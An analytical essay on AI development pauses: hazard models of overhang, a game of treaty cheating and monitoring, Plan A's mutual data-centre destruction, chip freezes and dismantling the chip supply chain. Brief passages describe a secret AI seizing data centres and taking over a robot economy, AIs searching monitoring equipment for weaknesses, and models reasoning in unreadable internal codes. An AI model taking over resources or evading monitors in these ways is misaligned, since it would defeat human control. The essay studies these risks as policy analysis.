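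Cumulative hazard is the sum of the monthly chances of catastrophe, and a cumulative hazard of H corresponds to a probability of 1 − e<sup>−H</sup>. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a full-speed takeoff has a 75% chance of catastrophe, or a cumulative hazard of 1.386. A twelve-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the hazard, because the first model is not very dangerous, and removes 0.201. This lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 points, to about 70%, even though nobody has learned anything about safety.

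A pause helps less the later it starts, because the risk it removes hardly changes with the starting date, while the risk added by waiting grows with the danger of the model the laboratory is holding. The two are equal for a pause that starts in month 12.8, when capability is only about a third of the way up the scale. A year-long pause that starts after that raises the overall risk, again assuming that safety research achieves nothing. If a full-speed takeoff lasted 36 months instead of 18, the break-even date would be month 30 and an immediate pause would reduce the risk by only 2.3 points.

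On these numbers an overhang makes a pause safer, the opposite of what Belrose feared. This is because the model assumes that step hazard is proportional to speed, so a laboratory that moves twice as fast faces twice the step hazard per month for half as many months, and the total stays the same. State hazard makes up half of the full-speed danger in the example. An instant leap from the bottom of the scale to the top would avoid all of it, so the chance of catastrophe would be 50%, against 75% for the gradual path. People who worry about fast takeoff would not accept that such a leap is the safest way to build superintelligence, because it leaves no time to find faults in one model before building the next.

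*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* notes, citing Trammell and Aschenbrenner, that its result would reverse if step hazard rose more than proportionally with speed. It identifies this as the overhang worry but does not model it.

The result can easily reverse, as a simple case shows. Suppose step hazard per month rises with the square of speed, so doubling speed quadruples it. At a level the laboratory now crosses twice as fast, it spends half as long, so state hazard halves and step hazard doubles. The two were equal before, so total danger at that level rises by a quarter. Total danger rises at every level the laboratory crosses faster than it would have without the pause, so the pause makes catastrophe more likely no matter when it starts.

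A weaker relationship is enough to change the outcome after a long pause. A three-year pause makes the laboratory about 3.5 times as fast over the final stretch, and a power of 1.45 is then enough, rather than 2. Nobody has measured this power, but Belrose's argument that developers need time between models to correct mistakes is a reason to think it exceeds one.

### What safety research changes

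The results so far assume that safety research achieves nothing, which is harsh. In the main version of the model, safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later system less dangerous. A month of this research at the usual 5% share removes 8.3% of all later danger. This figure, too, rests on judgment. The AI Futures Project thinks the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* treats that regime as a twelve-month pause and works out how productive safety research would have to be to produce that reduction.

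With that productivity, a one-year pause at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15% if the laboratory moves its research compute to safety during the pause and retraces the old path afterwards. This reduction is far larger than any effect of the overhang itself, but it depends on lessons from early models still holding for much stronger ones. If half of the knowledge becomes useless during the takeoff, the same pause leaves a risk of about 31%. If safety research is a quarter as productive, a one-year pause still lowers the risk by about 21 percentage points, though that calculation assumes the laboratory returns to its full research share afterwards instead of retracing the old path.

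In Gan's second paper, a three-year pause by both countries leaves a 2.3% chance of catastrophe, compared with 80% if they race. The leader rushes through its whole takeoff in 3.6 months after the pause, but accumulated safety knowledge more than offsets the added risk. The 2.3% figure assumes that the first country to finish its takeoff ends the danger from both. For a two-year pause, dropping that assumption raises the risk from 7% to 79%, because the follower goes on to complete its own takeoff with less safety knowledge.

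If Belrose is right that researchers learn little from weak systems, both the value of a pause and the best time to start it would change. Suppose safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff and half of early knowledge is lost. The best year-long pause then starts in month 9.2 and leaves a risk of 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. The later start lowers the risk only slightly because the laboratory passes through dangerous levels of capability with less protection before the pause.

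Bostrom explains more fully why safety research might be more productive once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Before then, researchers work on its forerunners and progress is moderate. Once they have AGI, they can probe it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the work. He expects very rapid gains for some weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps a year after that, and then slower progress as the easier problems run out. In his models, for a wide range of starting risks, the best policy is to pause for months or a few years between reaching AGI and deploying it. Where the decision-maker can also choose how fast to reach AGI, the best policy in many of the models is to hurry.

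His conclusions come from a different standard as well as different assumptions. He counts only the interests of people now alive, most of whom will die of age or disease if nobody builds superintelligence, so in his models each year of delay adds deaths. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* measures catastrophe and, separately, the services customers lose.

Bostrom lists overhang among fourteen ways a pause could backfire, but his equations for the best launch date do not include it. In his version of overhang, hardware and algorithms keep improving during the halt. In an extreme case, the pause lasts until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware, and no government can control them.

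The short pause he favours would build up little stored-up progress. At the rate in Gan's example, six months of waiting doubles compute and makes research about 1.4 times as fast. A freeze lasting decades, like the one MIRI proposes, would avoid the danger he describes only if it stopped hardware and algorithms from improving.

### How accumulating chips help a cheat

An overhang can also cause a freeze to break down. Gan considers two countries that have both stopped building stronger AI, with one of them six months ahead. If the follower secretly resumes work, it advances through its own research, which speeds up as its compute grows, and through diffusion, which means picking up what the leader already knows. In the model, diffusion closes 10.6% of the capability gap each month.

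Diffusion supplies about 81% of the follower's progress at first, but it fades as the gap narrows, and the last stretch depends on the follower's slow research. The follower therefore takes 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, even though the lead is only six months. The six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time are judgments by the AI Futures Project, and the diffusion rate is set to make the equations match them.

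While both sides comply, the gap between them stays the same, but the follower's compute grows. The later it started a secret programme, the more chips it would have and the less time it would need to catch up. The table gives the follower's catch-up time at different dates in a planned 36-month pause, and the amount of monitoring needed to deter cheating. Monitoring is measured as the number of findings per month that inspectors would be expected to make if a country were cheating.

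| Months into the pause | Catch-up time after secret violation (months) | Monitoring needed (findings per month) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 |

The monitoring figures come from a small game. Each government gets 2.5 units of value if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats undetected. If inspectors find the violation within the catch-up time, the other side can restart, and the cheater gets only 1.0. Cheating is no better than complying once the chance of discovery in that time reaches about 32%, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is roughly 2.5. The shorter the catch-up time, the more monitoring it takes to reach that chance.

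Neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 units it gains by cooperating. At the assumed cost, this limits inspections to 0.056 findings per month, which is enough to deter cheating only if catching up takes at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months in month 18.9. After that, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to the countries paying for it, so the agreement can fail even though neither side has visibly gained on the other. In the AI Futures Project's own plan, the pause lasts five years.

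The direction of this result is more reliable than the date. Halving the monitoring cost keeps cooperation possible until month 31.8, when the remaining pause is too short for the game to apply, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, cooperation stops being possible earlier, at month 10.9. When the pause begins, a follower with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up, so at the assumed monitoring cost such rivals cannot reach an agreement at any date.

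The choice of catastrophe risks matters just as much. The game uses milder risks than the takeoff scenario. With the scenario's risks, a race at the start of the pause is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting even after catching the follower cheating. The leader's threat to restart becomes believable only in month 6.1, when safety research has made a race less dangerous, and cooperation then lasts until month 10.4. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, cooperation ends almost immediately.

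The game also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In the example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the stopped leader. But the leader does research so much faster that it still finishes its takeoff first, even if it waits the full three years before restarting. If finishing first is what matters, cheating gives the follower no decisive advantage. The result applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it to coerce its rival.

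### The same equations when compute stops growing

All the catch-up described so far comes from growth in compute during the pause, which a freeze that stopped chip production would remove. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* works out part of this case. Without growth in compute, a laboratory that starts late needs the same half of its compute as before to retrace its path. In the paper's example, waiting a year at the start without learning anything about safety would then raise the chance of catastrophe by about 0.7 percentage points, instead of lowering it by 4.7 as it does when compute grows.

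Gan does not extend the calculation to the follower's catch-up time, but the equations allow it. If a follower starts to cheat d months into the pause, its progress v months later is

own research at the start × 2<sup>(d + v)/12</sup> × φ(F<sub>B</sub>)/φ(0) + 10.6% of the remaining gap

where F<sub>B</sub> is the follower's capability. The date of the violation, d, enters only through the power of two, which stands for growth in research compute. With no growth that factor is always one, and d drops out. The gap does not change while both sides comply, so a follower that cheats in month 24 faces exactly the problem it would have faced on the first day.

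In a simpler case without diffusion, a follower that is L months of full-speed research behind and does research at a fraction κ of the leader's speed needs L/κ months to catch up. A follower six months behind and half as fast needs twelve months, regardless of the date.

With diffusion restored and Gan's other numbers unchanged, the catch-up time is about 15.1 months throughout the pause. It exceeds 12 months even on the first day because the follower's research no longer speeds up while it is catching up. The catch-up time therefore never falls to the critical 6.9 months, and the limit at month 18.9 disappears. Monitoring then has to deter the leader, whose own window Gan fixes at 12 months. This takes 0.032 findings per month, a rate that can be sustained for as long as the assumed payoffs hold. If a tenth of the follower's chips failed each year, its catch-up time would rise to more than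 16 months for a violation three years into the pause.

This supports including chips in a freeze, but only if research capacity really stops growing. A secret chip factory would restore growth, and better methods might too, if covert researchers found ways to run more experiments on each chip. A freeze on chips but not algorithms could therefore leave a slower version of the same problem.

The table shows how a single laboratory that paused at the start of its takeoff recovers under the growth equation. In the first case, compute doubles every six months throughout. In the second, compute stays constant during the freeze and resumes doubling the day it ends. In the third, a tenth of the chips fail each year of the freeze, and factories then need two years before they can do more than replace failures. In all three cases, the laboratory uses half its compute for research after the freeze.

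| Length of freeze | Takeoff if compute kept doubling (months) | Takeoff if compute stood still and then doubled as before (months) | Takeoff if chips failed and factories needed two years (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 11.2 | 18.0 | 31.5 |
| 2 years | 6.5 | 18.0 | 32.6 |
| 3 years | 3.6 | 18.0 | 33.7 |
| 5 years | 1.0 | 18.0 | 35.9 |

A longer freeze makes the recovery faster only if compute grows during the freeze. The five-year figure in that column is not a forecast, because a single large training run can take longer than a month. If compute stays constant, the takeoff lasts 18 months however long the freeze was, and the freeze delays everything by its own length. If chips fail and factories have to restart, progress after the freeze is slower than it was before.

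The failure rate and the two years of rebuilding are illustrative, because neither of Gan's papers models a chip industry. In both, compute rises at a fixed rate, with no factories that could close or engineers who could leave. Research teams also stay together during a pause and resume at full productivity however long they have been idle. Bostrom's models of launch timing don't include chip production either.

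The last column is not very sensitive to the rebuilding time. If factories needed ten years to recover from a three-year freeze, and no more chips failed after it ended, the laboratory would complete its takeoff on the surviving machines in about 37 months, long before the new factories could help. This is because, in the model, the freeze starts when AI can already automate software engineering, and research speed grows only with the square root of compute. If the freeze began earlier, or research depended more heavily on compute, the loss of chip production would matter more.

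## Scenario analyses: freezing algorithms, freezing chips, or dismantling the supply chain

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* started an argument about which part of AI progress a freeze should hold back. It describes, year by year, a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. Without the agreement, superintelligence would arrive around 2030. The forecasting group, the source of many of Gan's numbers, also describes Plan S, a complete shutdown of AI development, which it thinks might be even better. Critics have since argued for freezing chips instead of algorithms, or for destroying the industry that makes chips.

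| Design | Chips | Algorithms | What developers could use at once after a breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | The world's stock grows about 10,000-fold between 2030 and 2040 | Regulators slow research and ban dangerous methods, but researchers publish what they find | All the new chips, unless a rival destroys them, and the banned methods |
| Chip freeze | Governments restrict supply | Research continues, perhaps more slowly | Roughly the chips they had before |
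| Plan S | Factories keep running, as one critic reads the plan | Development stops | Every chip made during the shutdown |
| Plan S with the supply chain dismantled | Governments destroy many chips, the factories and the machines inside them | Development stops | Surviving and hidden chips |

### Plan A: hold back algorithms, keep building chips

Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, outlines the agreement in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and use sales records to find existing ones. The AI Futures Project thinks they could trace 98.5% of the existing chips. The governments move the chips they find to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. Companies keep training stronger AI there, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s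 they stop at about the level of the best human experts and set millions of such AIs to work on making superintelligence safe. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Thomas Larsen, a co-author, says the aim is to spread development over "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of one year.

The deal is designed so that most of the improvement in AI would come from larger training runs rather than better algorithms. This is because governments would have a way to destroy the added chips if the deal failed, while nobody can recall a method that everyone knows.

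The plan is meant to slow research on algorithms partly by requiring companies to publish their methods, so that a company that pays for a discovery also hands it to its rivals. In a discussion of the plan on LessWrong, an online forum where many people who work on AI risk post, one participant reports the objection that researchers like to publish, so the rule could make corporate research more attractive to them. A member of the project reportedly found this objection compelling and said that the slowdown would have to come mainly from regulation.

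The group behind the plan would wait no longer than 2040, partly because it expects the agreement to weaken. Alexander gives the example of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The group also calculates that a secret project using the 1.5% of chips that are untraced could reach a dangerous level in somewhat more than a decade. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms keep improving, and eventually a university's computers might be enough to train a dangerous system.

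In a comment under Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a member of the project estimates a roughly 10% chance that a secret project would reach the level of top human experts undetected before 2040, and a roughly 50% chance that the deal would dissolve or degrade significantly by then. Since a breakdown is that likely by this estimate, whether the plan is a good one depends heavily on the stored-up progress a breakdown would release.

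The story is not evidence that such an agreement would last. Alexander says that the story's America makes only good decisions by design, while other countries behave as they normally would. According to Mowshowitz, Richard Ngo, who commented on drafts, complained that readers cannot easily tell which events are goals and which are there for realism. The AI Futures Project says in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* that it still has "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategy. But writing a detailed story requires deciding where every country's chips are and what happens when somebody cheats, and critics can use those details to work out what a breakdown would look like.

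### The "dry tinder" calculation

The research organisation Forethought did this in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. The essay compares Plan A to a city that halts a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with wooden structures for studying the fire. The wood is the compute that accumulates while governments hold algorithms back. The calculation has three steps:

- The AI Futures Project expects the world's compute to grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or fivefold, from 2030. Three years of this growth make the stock roughly 100 times larger by the start of 2033.
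- One more year at that rate, followed by six years at about 0.2 orders of magnitude, makes it roughly 100 times larger again by 2040. The total increase since 2030 is 10,000-fold.
- The project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes takeoff about five times as fast. A breakdown in 2033 therefore brings a takeoff 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast, and one in 2040 a takeoff 5<sup>4</sup> = 625 times as fast, which Forethought rounds to 600.

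A takeoff that would have lasted a year with the chips of 2030 would last about two weeks if the freeze broke down in 2033 and about 14 hours if it broke down in 2040.

These figures are sensitive to the inputs. The project gives a range of 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude for annual growth in the later 2030s, which puts the 2040 figure between about 240 and 1,600. If annual growth in orders of magnitude were half as large throughout, the 2040 figure would be 25. Gan's example, in which research speed rises with the square root of compute, gives a speedup of 10 times in 2033 and 100 times in 2040. A year-long takeoff would then take about five weeks in 2033 or less than four days in 2040.

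Growth could well be slower than the scenario assumes. On LessWrong, one participant asked what would happen if investors lost confidence, if electricity or chip factories ran short for years, or if robots took much longer than software to become useful. The authors replied that such bottlenecks exist but are too weak to prevent the growth the scenario describes. If growth is slower, Plan A would deliver less of the prosperity it promises, but it would also leave less stored-up progress to drive a rapid catch-up if the plan broke down.

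A reader of Forethought's essay raised a different objection, that some research steps take a fixed time however many chips a laboratory has. If an experiment takes a week, a developer with 10,000 times the compute still waits a week before using the result to plan the next one. To fit a year of progress into a day, the developer would have to work around nearly every such delay at once, with no time to test the workarounds.

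The table shows how such delays would affect a takeoff that would last a year with 2030 chips. It assumes that some fraction of that year consists of steps that more compute cannot shorten, and that the rest speeds up as Forethought expects. The fractions are illustrative.

| Part of the year that compute cannot shorten | Takeoff after a breakdown in 2033 | Takeoff after a breakdown in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
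| None | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 1% | 18 days | 4 days |
| 5% | 32 days | 19 days |
| 10% | 50 days | 37 days |

If even a small fraction of takeoff consists of fixed delays, it can't be over in hours. When that fraction is 10%, seven more years of building chips shorten takeoff by less than two weeks. The fivefold rule already allows for some waste, since ten times the compute brings only five times the speed, but it sets no minimum length for takeoff. The reader's objection therefore weakens the most dramatic figure but not the main worry, because a takeoff of five weeks would still be ten times as fast as one lasting a year.

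Like chips, unused algorithms can pile up. Under Plan A, a body called the Consortium decides which published algorithms are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could apply all the banned ones almost immediately. This algorithmic overhang is unusually accessible because the rules require companies to explain each method publicly. Forethought does not estimate its size, and some banned methods might need months of full-scale testing before they worked.

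More countries and companies also become able to start a very fast takeoff during the 2030s. One LessWrong participant made the same point, arguing that with research public and weaker countries catching up, the world would go from the one or two leading companies that might build superintelligence now to dozens. Forethought thinks this makes the freeze unstable. If any project could secretly reach superintelligence within a week, a government that suspected a rival of trying would be tempted to go first.

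How much harm this does depends on what would have happened without Plan A. Forethought considers someone who thinks an ordinary takeoff already has a 99% chance of killing everyone. For that person, a takeoff 100 times faster adds little risk. It adds far more for someone who puts the risk at 10% because they expect a shortage of compute to prevent AI from rapidly improving its own software. Plan A would remove that shortage, so its breakdown could cause a fast takeoff that would not otherwise have happened.

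### Mutual destruction of data centres

The AI Futures Project accepts that compute left unused under an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff. *How to pace the US frontier*, its set of proposals for domestic regulation, gives this risk as the reason for "mutually assured compute destruction", a central part of Plan A.

Under this arrangement the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese forces, and China puts its own in Canada. Each country's chips stop working unless they regularly receive an encrypted message from the other country. If one side detects that the other has broken the deal, it withholds its messages and destroys the other's data centres. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with the project's director Daniel Kokotajlo, describes the purpose as making progress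 reversible, with only the compute added since the deal at stake.

Each country also keeps chips in what Forethought calls cold storage, as many as it had before the agreement. If the destruction worked, a race would restart with roughly the hardware of 2030, although everyone would know better algorithms. If it failed, the race would restart with up to 10,000 times as much hardware.

Forethought doubts that inspectors would notice a violation in time. A takeoff might finish within days, or a cheating country might copy its best models and methods to a safe place just before it was bombed, then lead the race to rebuild. It could also set millions of AIs as capable as human experts to look for weaknesses in the monitoring equipment. Forethought suggests training AIs everywhere to refuse such work, but admits this is difficult because people trying to strengthen the monitoring also have to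 study its weaknesses.

A government that noticed a violation would also have to act quickly. Given time, the cheating country could prepare to disrupt the attack, fly in troops to defend its data centres and secretly disable the switches in its chips. Keeping each country's armed forces far from its own data centres would help. Enforcement would be harder with more countries. If Europe reached the frontier with some data centres that only America could strike and others that only China could strike, neither could stop Europe alone, and each would have to trust its rival to strike the rest.

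These two difficulties are less severe if takeoff includes steps that cannot be sped up. Inspectors who need three days to confirm a violation would be far too late for a 14-hour takeoff, but not for a five-week one.

Extra time does not help with Forethought's main doubt, which is whether a government would go through with the destruction. The fear of retaliation that keeps a country from striking first in nuclear deterrence would also keep it from enforcing this deal. If America cheats, China can destroy American data centres and lose its own, or keep its data centres and race. Destruction would leave China further behind in the race. In the scenario, China holds about 20% of the world's compute in 2040 and the United States 35%, but of the compute left in cold storage, China holds 8% and the United States 80%. By enforcing the deal, China would go from about half of America's compute to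 a tenth of it.

Destroying data centres alone would not be enough, either. A country that kept its chip factories could soon replace what it had lost, and one that kept its robots could soon build new factories. Plan A therefore confines both chip factories and robots to zones that the rival can destroy. Forethought says these zones would contain most of the physical economy by the late 2030s. It notes that the chipmaker Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to lift export controls on its chips, and expects the pressure against bombing most of the economy to be far greater.

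As a possible remedy, Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the attack without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy most of the world's industry.

The threat to destroy data centres is better suited to a sudden violation than to a gradual breakdown. One participant on LessWrong argues that countries rarely leave arms agreements all at once and more often cheat in quiet, deniable ways too minor to provoke retaliation. If both sides relax the rules little by little, neither has a good reason to attack on any given day, and the stored-up potential for rapid progress is still there when the rules no longer bind anyone.

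The AI Futures Project thinks mutual destruction matters less for domestic rules because less progress is stored up under them. It expects China to catch up with a halted United States in about a year, as in Gan's model, so the United States could not hold progress back for much longer than that. At the growth rate of Plan A's first years, a one-year delay multiplies compute by five and makes takeoff about three times as fast, compared with 625 times after ten years.

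Companies could store up some progress even during a short domestic pause, though. The simplest version in *How to pace the US frontier* would make companies spend all their compute on serving outside customers, so that they could not train new models. The paper warns that companies might generate and stockpile training data in advance, and that their engineers would keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply. A company that did this would restart with data ready for its next training run, even if it had bought no new chips.

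### Holding chips down while algorithms advance

Forethought leans towards the opposite design, in which governments would ban building more compute and chip factories but let AI improve slowly through better algorithms. If the agreement broke down, nobody would own 10,000 times the old stock of chips. Developers would already be using most of the methods they knew, so the breakdown would release little software progress at once. In Gan's equations, a secret violation also stops getting easier over time once compute stops growing.

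The main drawback is that progress through algorithms is probably harder to make safe. Developers with plenty of compute can run very large models that reason in written text, which people can read and check. When compute is scarce, they have more reason to use smaller models that reason in internal numerical codes, often called neuralese, which people cannot read. Forethought considers this drawback serious, but thinks humanity will eventually have to learn to make such systems safe unless it is willing to enforce a permanent ban on them.

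A secret project could also steal algorithms more easily than a data centre, and an algorithm that makes permitted systems ten times more efficient may do the same for hidden ones. Forethought suggests improving security, favouring algorithms that work only at large scale, and designing software so closely around particular chips that it runs badly on others. Nobody has shown that these measures would work against a determined government.

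Some participants in the LessWrong discussion think leaks are a reason to restrict research itself. One fears that somebody will publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, and wants only vetted researchers to handle advanced AI knowledge, with American and Chinese officials present in each other's laboratories. Another replies that both governments would then know the efficient algorithm, and each could run it in secret. The agreement would hold only if both feared superintelligence enough to refuse to build it even when they could do so undetected.

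Forethought is unsure which design is safer, but prefers restricting chips because it keeps more options open. Governments will learn over time whether they can detect violations quickly, eliminate secret projects and keep efficient algorithms from leaking. If they restrict chips first, they can still build more later should they find that they cannot make unreadable AI safe. Building chips first is harder to reverse, because governments that then find they cannot verify the deal have to destroy extremely valuable data centres and factories, which the owners will resist.

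But countries can destroy chips, however reluctantly, while they can't erase knowledge of an algorithm. The argument leaves this out, and it favours Plan A. Years of software progress would close off options too, because a later shortage of compute would slow a secret project less. Switching to chips also takes time, as Forethought notes, and would take longer if the people who build factories had moved to other work.

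A LessWrong participant who favours a similar design, called Plan A*, thinks that heavy restrictions on the supply of compute would on their own gain 15 to 30 years in many possible futures. Algorithms would keep improving, but much more slowly. This is a personal estimate with no published calculation, and it depends on how much algorithmic research needs large numbers of chips. If a few thousand chips are enough for most discoveries, the freeze would gain much less time. Another participant ranked the idea among about five plans that can compete with Plan A.

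### Dismantling the supply chain

Plan S would stop the development of stronger AI. Its authors think its main weakness is that the agreement would probably break down eventually. Mowshowitz reports that this is why they prefer Plan A, which continues that development and gives people a share of the gains while the plan lasts.

One critic on LessWrong thinks Plan S makes this weakness worse by leaving chip factories and chip research unrestricted. If Moore's law continued for several more decades, the takeoff after a breakdown would be much faster, and the shutdown might do more harm than good. The critic would instead reduce the number of chips and factories and ban research on more efficient chips. Even if someone later left the deal, the lack of compute would limit how fast takeoff could go. The critic considers this a more robust protection than Plan A's.

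Another participant proposed that China, the United States and its allies go much further and destroy a large part of the existing chips, the factories, the most advanced lithography machines and the equipment that makes those machines. The most advanced lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The governments would also disperse the teams at all the companies involved so that the teams' knowledge disappeared. Scher and colleagues also considered decommissioning the supply chain, but this proposal makes the loss of skill a deliberate goal.

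The proposer expects a breakdown to be much less alarming as a result. Even if all countries started racing on the day the deal failed, they would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the supply chain and train advanced AI again, and they could use that time to negotiate a new agreement. This estimate is a guess, and other participants asked for a proper study of how fast countries could rebuild, since the whole case depends on it.

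A milder variant in the same discussion would stop the production of advanced lithography machines, shut down existing ones over some years and buy back chips for other uses such as scientific simulation. Its author thinks this could return chip technology to roughly its 2005 level, but concedes that it would be politically much harder than halting AI alone because it would affect every kind of computer.

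The proposer of full dismantling also has little faith in regulating algorithms. In an invented example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a method that makes its AI more pleasant to use but turns out to make it smarter too. The American regulator has 200 staff and a long list of other complaints, and by the time it raises the matter with its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have copied the technique. The proposer doubts that such regulation could slow progress by more than a factor of two, and trusts governments far more to control factories and machines, because these are physical objects. This last point is strong, since an inspector can more easily see whether a factory is running than whether a training method is dangerous.

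The two sides also disagree about how much more dismantling would cost than Plan A. The proposer first guessed that it would cause at most twice the financial loss. Another participant objected that delaying explosive growth by a century is far worse than delaying it by ten years, especially since Plan A allows much growth in the meantime. The proposer then suggested that announcing Plan A would cause a stock market crash 30% to 50% as large as the one from dismantling.

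Another participant questioned whether slow recovery is enough of a gain. If AI barely advances during the freeze and is little used, people will have learned less that helps them afterwards, even if the later takeoff is slow. The proposer's answer relies on the world improving in other ways over a very long pause. If the great powers of 2126 were as friendly as France and Germany are now, they could restart AI development carefully together. Someone who expects the deal to fail early, or does not expect international relations to improve, has much less reason to accept its drawbacks.

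### A secret project with 100,000 chips

One Plan A author thought the dismantling proposal was plausibly as good as Plan A, but worried that it would make secret projects more dangerous. Under Plan A, a secret project with about 100,000 chips gives a country little advantage, because the permitted data centres are so much larger. After dismantling, the same project might be decisive. In the author's illustration, it is 2040 and people have learned to live with few computers. Talks on how to restart AI safely have made no progress. The secret project has made its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient and is a few years from automating AI research.

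A hidden stock of chips is more dangerous when everyone else has fewer. The scenario assumes the equivalent of about 200 million H100 chips worldwide at the start of 2029, so 100,000 hidden chips would be one in 2,000. If dismantling left one million chips under inspection, the hidden ones would equal a tenth of the legal stock. With algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient than those of 2030, they could do the work of 1 million to 10 million chips running the 2030 methods. That is still a small fraction of the 2029 total, so the secret project would advance much more slowly than the leading companies did before the freeze, and it would be ahead only because nobody else was advancing.

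The proposer of dismantling is less worried about such projects, because governments that had blown up their own lithography machines would have shown that they were afraid of AI and would be unlikely to build it in secret. If one did, the proposer thinks there is a more than 70% chance that spies would find out, and expects the other powers to bomb the site. Another participant countered that each country would have a reason to cheat even if both were afraid, because it could gain power by building AI somewhat stronger than the agreed limit. The proposer replied that countries sometimes keep their commitments anyway.

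A secret AI would also have fewer resources to exploit in a world without advanced chips. Under Plan A, it could try to seize part of the enormous legal data centres and then take over an economy already full of robots. If the chip supply chain had been dismantled, the AI would first have to build the chips and robots, and other countries would probably notice.

The hidden chips would also wear out. The proposer believes that most AI chips fail after about five years of use, so a project that began in 2030 with 100,000 of them would have few left by 2040. Even at the lower failure rate of 10% a year used earlier for illustration, only about 35,000 would still work. A secret project could last that long only if it kept a reserve of unused chips or found a way to make new ones. With the factories and their suppliers gone, making new chips would require secretly rebuilding the industry.

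## Measurements of how AI progress depends on compute and how fast followers catch up

Much of the dispute over freezes depends on how fast algorithms would improve if the supply of chips stopped growing, and on how quickly a developer can match capabilities that another developer already has. The speed of catch-up matters for secret projects and for anyone who starts again with few machines. Researchers can measure both rates at least roughly, but all the data come from years when the world's compute was growing fast, so nobody has observed either rate under a freeze.

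### What it costs to find a better algorithm

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, estimated the first quantity from the compute used for past discoveries. He chose two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, plus three earlier models they build on, because their developers had described the training in detail. He listed 36 innovations that these models use in pretraining, the main phase of training. For each one, he added up the FLOP of the training runs reported in the original paper and noted how powerful the hardware was. The table gives four examples, with hardware expressed in Nvidia H100 equivalents.

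| Innovation | What it does | FLOP used in the experiments | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into pieces a model can process | 9 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 0.02 |
| Transformer (2017) | The network design these models use | 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 0.09 |
| ZeRO (2020) | Divides the memory a training run needs among many chips | Negligible | 50 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up a core step of the transformer | 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 2.5 |

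Nine of the 36 needed almost no FLOP. They compute the same result more efficiently, so a brief test is enough, though it sometimes needs many chips at once.

Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could have developed under a legal cap on compute. Capping compute at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would limiting everyone to the hardware of eight H100s. He thinks a real cap would have ruled out fewer, since researchers short of compute would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. MIRI's draft agreement leaves clusters of up to sixteen H100s uninspected, twice the size of his hardware cap.

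Several of the study's limitations suggest the opposite. Published papers leave out failed experiments and often the larger runs that show whether a method still works at scale. The study also omits innovations inside closed laboratories and improvements to post-training, the later phase that teaches a model to reason and follow instructions. The omitted experiments could have used a lot of compute, since Epoch AI has estimated that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments.

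Discoveries have also become more expensive. Excluding innovations that needed almost no FLOP, the compute used to develop each one grew about 2.5-fold a year and the hardware about 2.1-fold, while computing power per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold. If the trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 will take 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. A laboratory whose stock was frozen at 100,000 H100s could still meet the median hardware requirement until about 2034. The requirement might also stop rising during a freeze, since researchers probably used more compute partly because they had more. This evidence suggests that a laboratory could keep developing new ideas for years under a chip freeze, but the freeze would limit how many it could test at once.

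### If experiments set the pace

That limit is central to *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker. They measure progress by the time horizon, the length of software task that an AI completes half the time. METR, an organization that tests AI models, found that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The forecast connects it to compute in two steps:

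growth in task length = γ × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency)

growth in algorithmic efficiency = r × growth in experimental compute

The paper puts γ at about 0.45 and uses an estimate of about 0.95 for r. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, task length grows about 0.9 times as fast. Slightly under half of that progress comes through algorithms.

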